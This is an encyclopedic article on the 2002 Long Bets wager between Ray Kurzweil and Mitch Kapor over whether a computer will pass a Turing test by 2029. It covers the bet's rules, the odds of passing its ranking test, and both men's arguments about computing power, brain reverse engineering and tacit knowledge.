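# The 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on a computer passing the Turing test by 2029

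## How the bet came about and what others then expected of AI

In April 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Each man put up $10,000, and the whole sum goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

### Turing's game and the chatbots that played it

The Turing test judges a machine by whether people who converse with it in text can tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. In what he called the imitation game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them both typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave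 the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes over the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human, and this is what most people now mean by the test. Some scholars think guessing gender was essential to the idea. The philosopher James Moor argued for the ordinary reading, though he granted in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) that Turing had proposed several variations.

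The interrogator communicates with the players by typing, so looks and voice play no part, and the questions can be about anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing did not explain the error, but a slow, wrong answer would help a machine pass as a man. He observed elsewhere in the paper that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away any man who pretended to be a machine.

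Turing's paper leaves a great deal open for a bet to settle. He suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right, but he did not specify how many there should be, how long they should ask questions, or whether they should know anything about computers. The figures people usually quote, five minutes and 70 percent, come from his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. He did not present these figures as a pass mark. In a 2025 interview, Kurzweil called the test "not very well defined" and said that Turing had given it about a page (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript*, 2025). A test lasting five minutes with an average person is far easier to pass than a long session with a suspicious expert, so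 he and Kapor had to write their own rules.

The fifty years in Turing's prediction ended in 2000, two years before the bet, and programs were still nowhere near the success rate he had predicted. The usual place to see them was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges chatted with programs and hidden people and rated how human each one seemed. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that judges at that year's round, held at Dartmouth College, questioned six programs and four people for about fifteen minutes each. They correctly told programs from people 91 percent of the time after five minutes and 93 percent after fifteen. One question that worked well was what the letter M looks like upside down. Some of the judges' few mistakes were about the humans, and at least one judge took three of the four for computers. The winner was Alice, a program by Richard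 Wallace of San Francisco.

Moor, who ran the event, told the newspaper that it would be "a long, long time" before any program could fool someone after a five-minute conversation. In his article the next year he counted Turing's 70 percent forecast as disconfirmed, partly because AI research had produced no serious competitors for the test. He wrote, in a passage that Salon (2003) quoted, that many AI scientists had little use for the test because their projects had nothing to do with human use of language. The Loebner results are therefore much better evidence of how weak chatbots were in 2000 than of what a well-funded laboratory could have built if it had tried. ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reported that the programs failed again in 2003, after the bet, when nine judges had five minutes with each of ten programs and two people.

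### Long Bets and the money

Kurzweil and Kapor placed their wager through Long Bets, an offshoot of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Stewart Brand, the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, led the foundation and presented Long Bets to an audience in San Francisco that same week. The rules for the wager, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), appeared on Kurzweil's website on April 9 and describe it as the intended first bet on Long Bets.

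Brand and Kelly wanted to make forecasters accountable. People forget most failed predictions, so a pundit making a forecast in 2002 about 2029 could usually expect nobody to check it. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker et al., 2002), the *Wired* feature that introduced the first wagers, explained that the project would publish the terms and keep track of the bet for as long as it took. In the mid-1990s, Kelly himself had bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 over Sale's prediction that civilization would be collapsing by 2020. He wrote in the same feature that the wager had forced both of them to refine their beliefs. His favorite precedent was the economist Julian Simon's 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the price of five metals. Simon won, and Kelly thought the result had done more to change minds about scarce resources than anything Simon ever wrote.

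The rules required each bet to run for at least two years, with at least $1,000 at stake, on a subject of social or scientific importance. The odds were always even, and there were no partial wins. Each bettor also had to argue why the subject mattered and why he expected to win. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet is still worth reading about because these arguments let later readers judge whether the winner was right for the reasons he gave or by luck.

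Bettors pay their stakes at the start, and the stakes count as charitable donations. Long Bets invests them, keeps half of the growth to cover its costs and leaves the other half in the pot, so the eventual gift may exceed the original sum. Kelly (2008), in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, explained that sending the winnings to charity avoids the laws against wagering. Tax law prevents the foundation from binding itself to a bettor's choice of charity, but the foundation promises to consider it. If the two bettors cannot agree on who has won, the foundation decides.

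If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Kapor founded Lotus Development, an early maker of personal computer software, and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (*Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Kurzweil was known for machines that recognize printed text and read it aloud to blind people, and by 2002 also for his books about the future of computing.

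Most people who used Long Bets in its first months put up the minimum. In *Wanna Bet?*, a *New York Times* article with the same title as the one in *Wired*, Harmon (2002) called the Turing test wager the biggest so far, at $20,000 in all. It remained the biggest until 2008, when Warren Buffett's million-dollar bet against hedge funds appeared on the site. Shortly before then, Kapor had told Kelly that he would double, triple or quadruple the stake, with Kurzweil or with anyone else who believed a computer would pass the test by 2029.

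### Where the year 2029 came from

Kurzweil had predicted the 2029 date before the bet. In the TWiT interview he dated the prediction to 1999, the year his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out, and the host, Leo Laporte, remembered hearing it from him at the time. Kurzweil reached the date by extending the long exponential growth in computing power, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns.

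History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* gives a different history, in which Kurzweil put the date at around 2020 in 1990 and had revised it to 2029 by 2005. The bet shows that he already held the later date in 2002. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he again expected computers to pass the test "by the end of the 2020s", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. If the 1990 figure is right, he postponed the date by nine years in the nine years to 1999, which is a classic bad sign in a technology forecast. He kept to 2029 after that, and in 2025 he saw no reason to change it.

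Kurzweil told Laporte that Stanford was so concerned by his prediction that it organized a worldwide conference in about 2000. He said several hundred AI experts came and agreed that computers would pass the test, but the consensus was that it would take a hundred years, and "I was the only person that said 30 years." In another telling, in LifeArchitect's *Ray Kurzweil*, about 80 percent of the experts agreed with him that human-level AI would come, but again expected it to take a hundred years.

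On April 1, 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which fits the place and year and may be the event in question. Two 1999 books, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, led to the symposium, according to the webcast announcement reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. Kelly, who helped launch Long Bets two years later, was also on the panel.

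The details of Kurzweil's account fit the record less well. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's long report dated four days after the symposium, describes nine speakers and an overflow crowd of 700 to 800 but mentions no poll of experts. Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel with people open to the idea of minds in machines. Kurzweil was not the only speaker thinking in decades. In a talk transcribed in the report, evidently by Moravec, the speaker expected robots to take "thirty, forty years" to advance from simple household machines to ones that reason, and remarked that the other speakers had been talking about much the same time scale. There were also doubters on the stage, including John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computing, who thought the field was waiting for a breakthrough. But the hundred-year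 consensus rests on Kurzweil's memory, and the number may come partly from the year in the symposium's title.

### Other forecasts and surveys

Kurzweil was not especially bold among people who published dates for advanced AI in the 1990s. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "Singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 1998 that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the new century. Both forecast something at least as hard as a machine that could pass for a person, on about the same schedule as Kurzweil.

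Researchers who remembered earlier forecasts had reason to be skeptical. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, one of many forecasts listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*. Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, said at a public debate that none of the predictions by Kurzweil, Moravec or the computer scientist Bill Joy would come true. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, this was partly because he did not expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

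Surveys from the following years give a rough idea of the range of opinion, though neither of the two most relevant ones used a representative sample of AI researchers. At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, a poll asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never", so fewer than one in five expected it by 2056. However, many of the respondents were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, which a text conversation cannot establish.

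For the other survey, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on building machines with general intelligence, when a computer would pass the Turing test. The median answers gave a 10 percent chance of a pass by 2020, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The bet's deadline falls between the first two dates, so the typical respondent would have favored Kapor, even though these were people who worked on general AI because they thought it could be done. Kurzweil's date was about a decade earlier than the one they gave even odds.

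Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reviewed a large collection of AI forecasts and found that experts and non-experts alike most often placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years ahead. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of thirty years was a little longer than the usual interval, which is mildly in his favor. The finding casts doubt on the sceptics' dates as well as his, since an expert who said 2100 had no better record.

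Kurzweil told Laporte that he made 147 predictions in 1999 about the year 2009 and that 86 percent were correct to within one year. He graded them himself. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, divided the same forecasts into 172 claims and had volunteers grade them. They rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. The wide gap suggests that much of the wording was loose enough for a friendly reader and a strict one to disagree. Even the volunteers' figure is respectable for predictions made ten years ahead, many of them specific. But the predictions mostly concerned products and habits that were already on the way in 1999, so their success is weak evidence for his forecast of a machine that nobody at the time knew how to build.

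## What a computer must do for Kurzweil to win

The $20,000 bet needed more precise wording than the forecasts that Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers graded so differently. Kurzweil prepared the rules in consultation with Kapor, and in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) recalled that agreeing on them took months of dialogue. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a test held under these rules before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if nobody holds a test. Passing some other Turing test would not count, even if everyone agreed that machines had done so.

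### The committee and the participants

*A Wager on the Turing Test* has a committee of three write the detailed procedures and choose the judges and the human foils, the people compared with the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and the two of them choose the third member. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a middle-ground position. Because the bet runs for 27 years, the rules also allow for a bettor's death. If neither a bettor nor his designee is available, the foundation must look for the person who best represents the views in that bettor's 2002 essay.

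Every committee member, judge and foil must be a "Human", which Kurzweil and Kapor defined as a biological person, as the term was understood in 2001, whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine. Because Kurzweil expected people to start merging with their machines, the definition excludes anyone with a neural implant that enhances intelligence, anyone genetically engineered beyond the human level of 2001, and anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by an outside computer. The sensible reading of the last exclusion is that nobody may use such help during the test, since a very literal reading might disqualify anyone who has learned something from a chatbot, which would now leave few candidates for the committee. Even on the sensible reading, a judge could not run a suspicious answer through AI-detection software, and a foil could not let a chatbot write the replies.

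Kurzweil and Kapor define a "Computer" as any nonbiological intelligence, including both hardware and software. It may include simulated neurons but not living neurons or a person, so a hidden operator typing the answers would break the rules. They set no limit on its size or cost and did not forbid it from searching the internet during a conversation.

### Seventy-two hours of chat

One trial involves three judges, three human foils and one computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, six of them with the computer. A session has at least three trials, or at least 72 hours of interviews. The medium is instant messaging as people understood it in 2001, which seems to rule out voice and video.

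The judges at Dartmouth in 2000 had about fifteen minutes with each candidate, and many other Turing tests have lasted five. Long Now Foundation's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* pointed out that two hours allow a much deeper conversation, which presumably makes the computer much easier to spot. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, agreed that the bet's rules are much harder than other interpretations of the test.

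The foils are instructed to respond in as human a way as they can, and the computer is supposed to do the same, but none of them has to tell the truth. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil explained that a machine needs this freedom because it cannot be honest about its origins and still pass. He thought this made the task somewhat harder for the machine than for the foils, who can talk about their own lives, because the machine has to invent a life and keep the details straight for two hours. He thought most people could not do this convincingly. Since the foils may lie too, a judge who catches a candidate in a made-up story has not necessarily found the computer.

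### Who can call a test

Kurzweil, his designee, any other committee member or the foundation may call a session, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. A committee member who calls a session before the final one in 2029 must pay for it or raise the money. The foundation can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions if it decides more would be too burdensome.

Kurzweil has a reason to hold a session as soon as he thinks a machine is good enough, because a pass would win him the bet and an early failure would lose him only the money spent on the session. Kapor has no reason to call a session, since he wins if none is held.

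In the text, Kurzweil and Kapor mention the final session only in passing. They did not set a date within 2029 or say who would pay, though they probably expected the foundation to, because they exempted this session from the rule that the caller pays. They also did not say who would choose the computer if nobody in particular called the session. This could matter a lot, because each session tests only one machine and Kurzweil would want the strongest available.

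### Two ways to fail

After the interviews, each judge marks every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes the human determination test if at least two of the three judges mark it as human. This is harder than fooling 30 percent of interrogators, as in Turing's forecast. A computer with an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of the three only about 22 percent of the time.

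The rank order test uses each candidate's median rank, the middle of the three ranks the judges gave. The computer passes if its median is at least as high as the medians of two of the three foils. Kurzweil needs the computer to pass both tests. In the following invented trial, it passes the human determination test but fails the rank order test.

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Votes for "human" | Median rank |
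|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 2 | human, 2 | machine, 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | human, 4 | human, 3 | human, 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | human, 3 | human, 4 | human, 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | machine, 1 | machine, 1 | human, 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 |

Judges A and B both mistake a real person for the machine, and only Judge C identifies the computer. The computer still fails, because its median rank of 2 is higher than Foil 3's but lower than the other two foils'. It would have passed if A and B had each ranked it one place higher. All three judges could mark all four candidates as human and still defeat the computer by ranking it last. Without the ranking, a computer could pass merely because the judges were reluctant to call anyone a machine.

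To be sure of passing the rank order test, the computer needs two of the three judges to put it in their top two, which means each finds it more human than at least two of the three human foils. Its median rank is then at least 3. Only one candidate can have a median of 4, because that requires first place from two judges, so at least two foils must tie with the computer or fall below it. With a median of 2, the computer passes only if at least two foils also have medians of 2 or less, and with a median of 1 it always fails.

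### The odds for a perfect imitation

If a computer imitated people so well that the judges could not tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random, its chance of passing the rank order test would be only 9/16, or about 56 percent.

To see why, put the four medians in order from highest to lowest. The computer is equally likely to be in any of the four places:

- In either of the top two places, it always passes, because at least two foils are level with it or below it.
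- In third place, it passes only if its median ties with the second. This tie occurs in 3,072 of the 13,824 possible combinations of three judges' rankings, a probability of 2/9.
- In fourth place, it passes only if its median ties with both the second and the third. This occurs in 384 combinations, a probability of 1/36.

The chance of passing is the average over the four places: (1 + 1 + 2/9 + 1/36) / 4 = 9/16.

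If a person secretly took the computer's place and the judges still ranked at random, that person would also fail 44 percent of the time. Three judges are too few to give a consistent result.

The human determination test need not reduce the computer's odds of passing any further. If each judge marks only the lowest-ranked candidate as a machine, the computer fails that test only when at least two judges rank it last, which also means it fails the rank order test. Judges who mark several candidates as machines would make a pass less likely.

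Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many of a session's three trials the computer has to pass, which greatly affects its chances. If only the ranking counted and the trials were independent, the perfect imitator would have about a 92 percent chance of passing at least one trial, 59 percent of passing at least two and 18 percent of passing all three.

Read literally, the text favors a single pass. Both conditions apply to one set of interviews and votes, and a computer that meets them has "passed the Turing Test". But if the computer can win on the first trial, it is hard to see why a session needs at least three. Requiring two passes out of three seems a reasonable compromise, though nothing in the text supports it. Requiring all three is the hardest to defend, because a person in the computer's place would fail more than four times out of five. For an even chance of passing all three,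 a computer would need about a 79 percent chance in each trial, which it could reach only if the judges tended to find it more human than the real people.

Extra sessions would help Kurzweil under any of these readings. With two early sessions and the final one, the perfect imitator would have about a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once if success in a session requires two passes, and about a 44 percent chance if it requires three.

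These figures are correct only if the trials are independent, which is also uncertain. The committee could choose new judges and foils for each trial or use the same ones throughout. Judges who had spent two hours with each candidate might well recognize them the next time and vote the same way, so the committee would learn little more from three trials than from one.

### What the committee would have to decide

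The biggest decision left to the committee is probably the choice of judges. The argument in Kurzweil's essay depended on the judge being "competent", and in his own essay Kapor had in mind a computer facing "a smart judge bent on exposing it". The rules of the bet require neither quality, only that the committee use its best judgment.

Kurzweil anticipated this dispute in *Passing the Turing Test*, a piece from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He imagined a news report in which critics reject a claimed pass because the judge did not know the state of the art in AI and had too little time. The bet's two-hour interviews address the complaint about time, but he and Kapor did nothing about the judge's knowledge.

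The first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, had already shown that a committee could change the outcome of a Turing test a great deal by choosing different judges. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, described the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organizers chose ten judges with no special expertise in computer science. Five of them took the winning program for a person after a conversation of about seven minutes, although computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people. The result is weak evidence of how a modern system would do over two hours, because the programs were very crude by today's standards and the organizers limited each conversation to a single topic.

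The choice of human foils also affects how hard the test is. Three of the 1991 judges took Cynthia Clay, who was chatting about Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one of them thought no human could know that much about him. The bet's rank order test requires the computer to match two foils, so one foil like Clay would not be enough for it to pass, but a committee that chose two like her would make the computer's task much easier.

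The committee also writes the instructions for the judges. In 1991 the organizers banned "trickery or guile". When Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub, the author of the winning program, how he would unmask it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, which the ban ruled out. A similar ban in 2029 would favor Kurzweil, so Kapor's side would presumably want the judges free to try anything.

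Another question is what to tell the judges about the candidates. The 1991 judges knew there were at least two people and at least two programs. Equipment trouble then left exactly two people in the contest, so a judge could not sensibly call one of them a machine without also calling a program human. Similarly, if a judge in the bet knows there is only one computer, the judge will normally mark only one candidate as a machine. If that candidate is a human foil, the computer gets a vote for "human".

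The 1991 judges ranked all the candidates and drew a line between the machines and the people. The bet's judges vote and rank separately, so unless the committee forbids it, a judge could mark the computer as human and still rank it below a human foil they marked as a machine.

Kurzweil and Kapor told the committee that its primary goal is to prevent cheating, and that it should follow Turing's 1950 paper as best it can on anything their rules don't cover. The paper will not help much in deciding how expert the judges should be, since Turing also left that open.

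The committee must decide how to resolve its own deadlocks. The third member could break a tie between the two sides if a majority is enough, but the rules do not establish that it is, and the members could deadlock over that too. The foundation would settle a dispute over the result, but it is less clear whether it could design a test if the committee failed to organize one.

Kurzweil and Kapor can still fill these gaps by amending the rules, but only on the grounds that the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible to carry out, or in conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. Kapor could argue that naive judges would defeat Turing's purpose, and Kurzweil could argue that requiring three passes out of three would be unfair. Both would have a good case, but both men must agree to any change. If either is unavailable, the committee decides.

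## Why Kurzweil expected a pass and Kapor did not

Both men explained their reasoning in essays called *Why I Think I Will Win*. Kurzweil argued that a machine would need fully human-level intelligence to pass a well-designed test, because no trick or simpler method would work, and he expected engineers to reach that level by 2029. Kapor (2002) agreed that a judge's freedom to ask about anything made the test very hard. He thought nobody could foresee when, or even if, a machine would pass, and he considered a pass by 2029 too unlikely to believe in, though he did not claim that a machine could never pass.

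Kurzweil had more to prove than Kapor. He had to show that there would be hardware as fast as a brain, a source for the software, and a way for the machine to learn what people know.

### Computing power

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected silicon hardware to reach that speed before 2020.

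A supercomputer reached the speed Kurzweil had estimated more than six years early. In June 2013 China's Tianhe-2 ran at 33.86 petaflops, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013), a summary of the twice-yearly ranking of the fastest machines. The previous leader, Titan, had reached 17.59 petaflops, just short of Kurzweil's figure. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts, nearly a million times as much power as a brain. The leader in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 110 times Kurzweil's estimate.

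A single AI chip now also comes close to the estimate, but only with low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 4 with 16-bit numbers. At double precision, which TOP500 (2026) uses for LineShine's figure, the chip reaches 0.033 petaflops. A "calculation" in a connection between neurons has no definite precision, so nobody can say which of these figures to compare with a brain.

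Later research mostly supports the size of Kurzweil's estimate. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. One method, close to Kurzweil's, is to estimate how many operations per second are needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Carlsmith found answers from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible by this method. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ operations per second, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure, was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent.

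Simulating the brain's biology would take much more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the electrical behavior of the cells and 10²⁵ if the simulation includes their metabolism. LineShine is fast enough only for the first. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put a functional simulation of all the brain's regions at about 10¹⁶ and accepted that modeling every neuron and connection more faithfully would take more.

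The hardware premise has held up better than anything else in either essay, but it was also the easiest to satisfy. Carlsmith's estimates apply only "given the right software", which he warned might be very hard to create. They also include only the computation needed to run a finished system, not to train it. In one of his examples, an image-recognition program needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as many. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is likewise for running a mind that already exists.

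### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns, which gave Kurzweil his date, goes further than ordinary exponential growth, because the rate of growth itself increases. He gave a simple mathematical version in the appendix. Let *W* be the world's knowledge, *V* the speed of computation and *N* the resources people devote to computing. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge (*V* = c₁*W*), that resources grow exponentially (*N* = c₃e^(c₄t)), and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to both speed and resources (d*W*/d*t* = c₂*NV*). Together these give

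*W* = *W*₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)],

which is an exponential inside an exponential. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions, and the first is doubtful. Chips could become harder to improve as they approach physical limits, however much people know.

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, quantified his law of accelerating returns. He wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year and the rate of progress every decade, so the next thirty years would bring 140 years of progress at the 2002 rate. He seems to have reached 140 by counting ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and ten at eight times. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the total is about 101 years, which is still a great deal of progress but shows how rough his calculation was.

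Yearly doubling now looks too fast, at least for the chips that matter most to AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 through 2025, after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Over the 27 years of the bet, yearly doubling would multiply performance per dollar by about 134 million, and 49 percent growth by less than 50,000. Three years is a short window, though, and *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's own chart and finds that the trend continued from 1900 through 2023. AI companies also spent much more on computing, so the computing power of their machines grew faster than performance per dollar.

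Even a reliable hardware trend would not have been enough to predict when a machine could hold a conversation. The programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, noted Kurzweil's reliance on exponential trends and rated his predictions 7 percent accurate, whereas Kurzweil gave himself 86 percent for his 2009 predictions. Luu's low score suggests that exponential trends are better for predicting hardware than for predicting how people will use it.

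### A small genome and a large library

Kurzweil proposed to develop the software by reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning it in detail, working out how each region processes information and building machines that use the same methods. He thought this was manageable mainly because the genome is small. He calculated that it contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, and the brain's initial design has to fit inside that. Engineers would therefore be dealing with a system roughly as complex as a large computer program.

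Those 23 million bytes are 184 million bits. By Kurzweil's count the brain has 10¹⁴ connections, or about 540,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot list them all. It can only encode rules by which a brain grows and learns, and most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience. Those rules might well be simple enough to understand. But the byte count does not include the living cells that carry out the rules, and what a short genome does may still be hard to work out.

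Kurzweil expected the machine to get its experience largely by reading. Once it could understand language at a human level, it would read the world's written material much faster than any person could. Kapor's best argument was against this step.

### Kapor's doubts

Kapor started from the premise that people have bodies, constantly perceive and act on their surroundings, have feelings that limit and shape what they can think, and are aware of themselves. They know what things look, sound, smell, taste and feel like, and they build their memories and identities from such experiences. A computer in 2002 had nothing resembling a body, senses or feelings. Kapor concluded that a smart judge could expose it by asking about the things that are most human.

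Kapor also asked how the machine would acquire the knowledge it needed. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning adds to it. Most of what they know, especially about physical and emotional life, is tacit, and they have never written it down and often could not. A machine that learned by scanning a library would therefore miss it, and Kapor thought the machine's real problem was "what the computer does not know and cannot know". The machine might become a savant with vast learning and strange gaps, which a judge would find as easy to spot as a human savant.

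Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. IBM's Watson beat two of the show's champions in 2011. Kapor thought a machine was much less likely to combine ideas in new ways with an imagination that matched everything people can do. He believed computer scientists overrated machines partly because they underrated people. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a physics student makes the same complaint, telling a friend that advocates of AI have "far underestimated the human mind".

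Kapor's distinction between recalling facts and doing something new no longer separates what computers can do from what they can't. According to Our World in Data, AI systems that struggled to count a few years ago can now solve complex mathematical problems, write software and create highly realistic images and videos. But Kapor's standard was everything people can do, so even many successes do not refute him.

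Kapor also pointed to AI's record of unkept promises. Early programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems led some researchers to expect general intelligence, which did not follow. In the 1980s investors funded expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These worked only in narrow areas, and many of the companies behind them failed. This history was a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to doubt Kurzweil's plan, which did not use expert systems.

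Finally, Kapor doubted that the brain is a computer in any useful sense. Nobody knew whether running the right algorithms would reproduce what people do when they are conscious, or how much depended on the hormones that regulate emotion. He wrote that scientists had always borrowed the metaphors of their age, such as the heart as a pump and the brain as a telephone switchboard, and he expected the brain-as-computer metaphor to be replaced too. The heart example supports him less than the switchboard one, because the heart really is a pump. Philosophers still argue about the computer metaphor. Voices of VR quotes one of them, Matt Segall, warning in June 2026 about how large language models affect how people understand their own minds.

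### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Kapor on the day the essays appeared. He agreed that expert systems were limited, but said that human intelligence rests mainly on recognizing patterns, which requires a completely different approach. He also argued that Kapor had overlooked the many narrow forms of AI already used in everyday systems.

Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, both physical and virtual. He agreed that emotion was at least as basic as reasoning. He called the ability to perceive and respond to emotion the most complex thing people do, so he expected it to be the main target of reverse engineering. He thought hormones were a small complication because the endocrine system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information.

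Kurzweil partly accepted the criticism of comparing the brain to a computer. The brain does not work like the computers of 2002, he wrote, because it uses analog processes under digital control. Digital machines can imitate analog processes, and engineers could also build analog hardware, which he expected to be more efficient. He suspected that Kapor believed in some further ingredient that no machine could have. Kurzweil thought the scale of the nervous system alone could explain the subtlety of human behavior.

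Kurzweil said Kapor's most compelling argument was that most experience is not book learning. He answered that AI systems would also learn by dealing directly with people and by watching huge amounts of human interaction online. This was a considerable change from the plan in his essay, where the machine taught itself by reading, and he did not explain how it would fit in all this learning, including years of contact with people, by 2029. He also conceded that a machine defending an invented life would need to surpass human intelligence to pass.

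### Whether text carries enough of human experience

Kapor did not distinguish between tacit knowledge that people have never written down and tacit knowledge that they cannot put into words. The second kind matters less in a Turing test than he supposed, because the human foils also have to type their answers. For example, a cyclist who cannot explain how she balances can tell the judge no more about it than a machine that has never ridden a bicycle.

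The first kind is harder for the machine. A judge can ask something nobody has asked before, such as what would happen to a damp towel left under a sleeping dog, and a person can answer by imagining the scene. The machine must have learned enough about towels, dogs and warmth to work out the answer.

Large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, have shown that text contains much more of this knowledge than Kapor thought. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. To predict well, a model has to learn patterns that no single author set out to explain, such as what people usually do after spilling hot coffee, or how an apology differs from an excuse. Besides the printed books Kapor had in mind, the collection includes forum posts and other informal writing in which people complain about their knees, describe smells and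 ask strangers for marriage advice.

Kapor was right that such a system can have odd gaps and that reading is only part of an education. Developers also train models on people's judgments of their answers, which is a modest version of the direct contact Kurzweil described, and many models now learn from images and sound as well. But Kapor's claim that knowledge of human experience "will not be found in books" was too strong, because the first chatbots to hold fluent conversations about everyday life had learned from text alone. Actual tests would have to show whether the remaining gaps are large enough for an expert judge to find in two hours.

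### Whether engineers had to understand the brain first

Kurzweil thought reverse engineering the brain would provide the software, but Kapor thought people would understand the brain too poorly for that to work. Kapor was right that understanding would come slowly. In 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. By Kurzweil's count, a human brain has some 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not by itself explain what the circuits do.

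This did not delay language models, because nobody built them by copying a brain. Their artificial neural networks are loosely inspired by biology, but their structure and training method came mostly from engineering and experiment. Our World in Data attributes much of the recent progress to scaling, which means more computing power, more data and bigger models. Carlsmith had already pointed out that the most efficient ways to perform a task "need not resemble the brain's ways".

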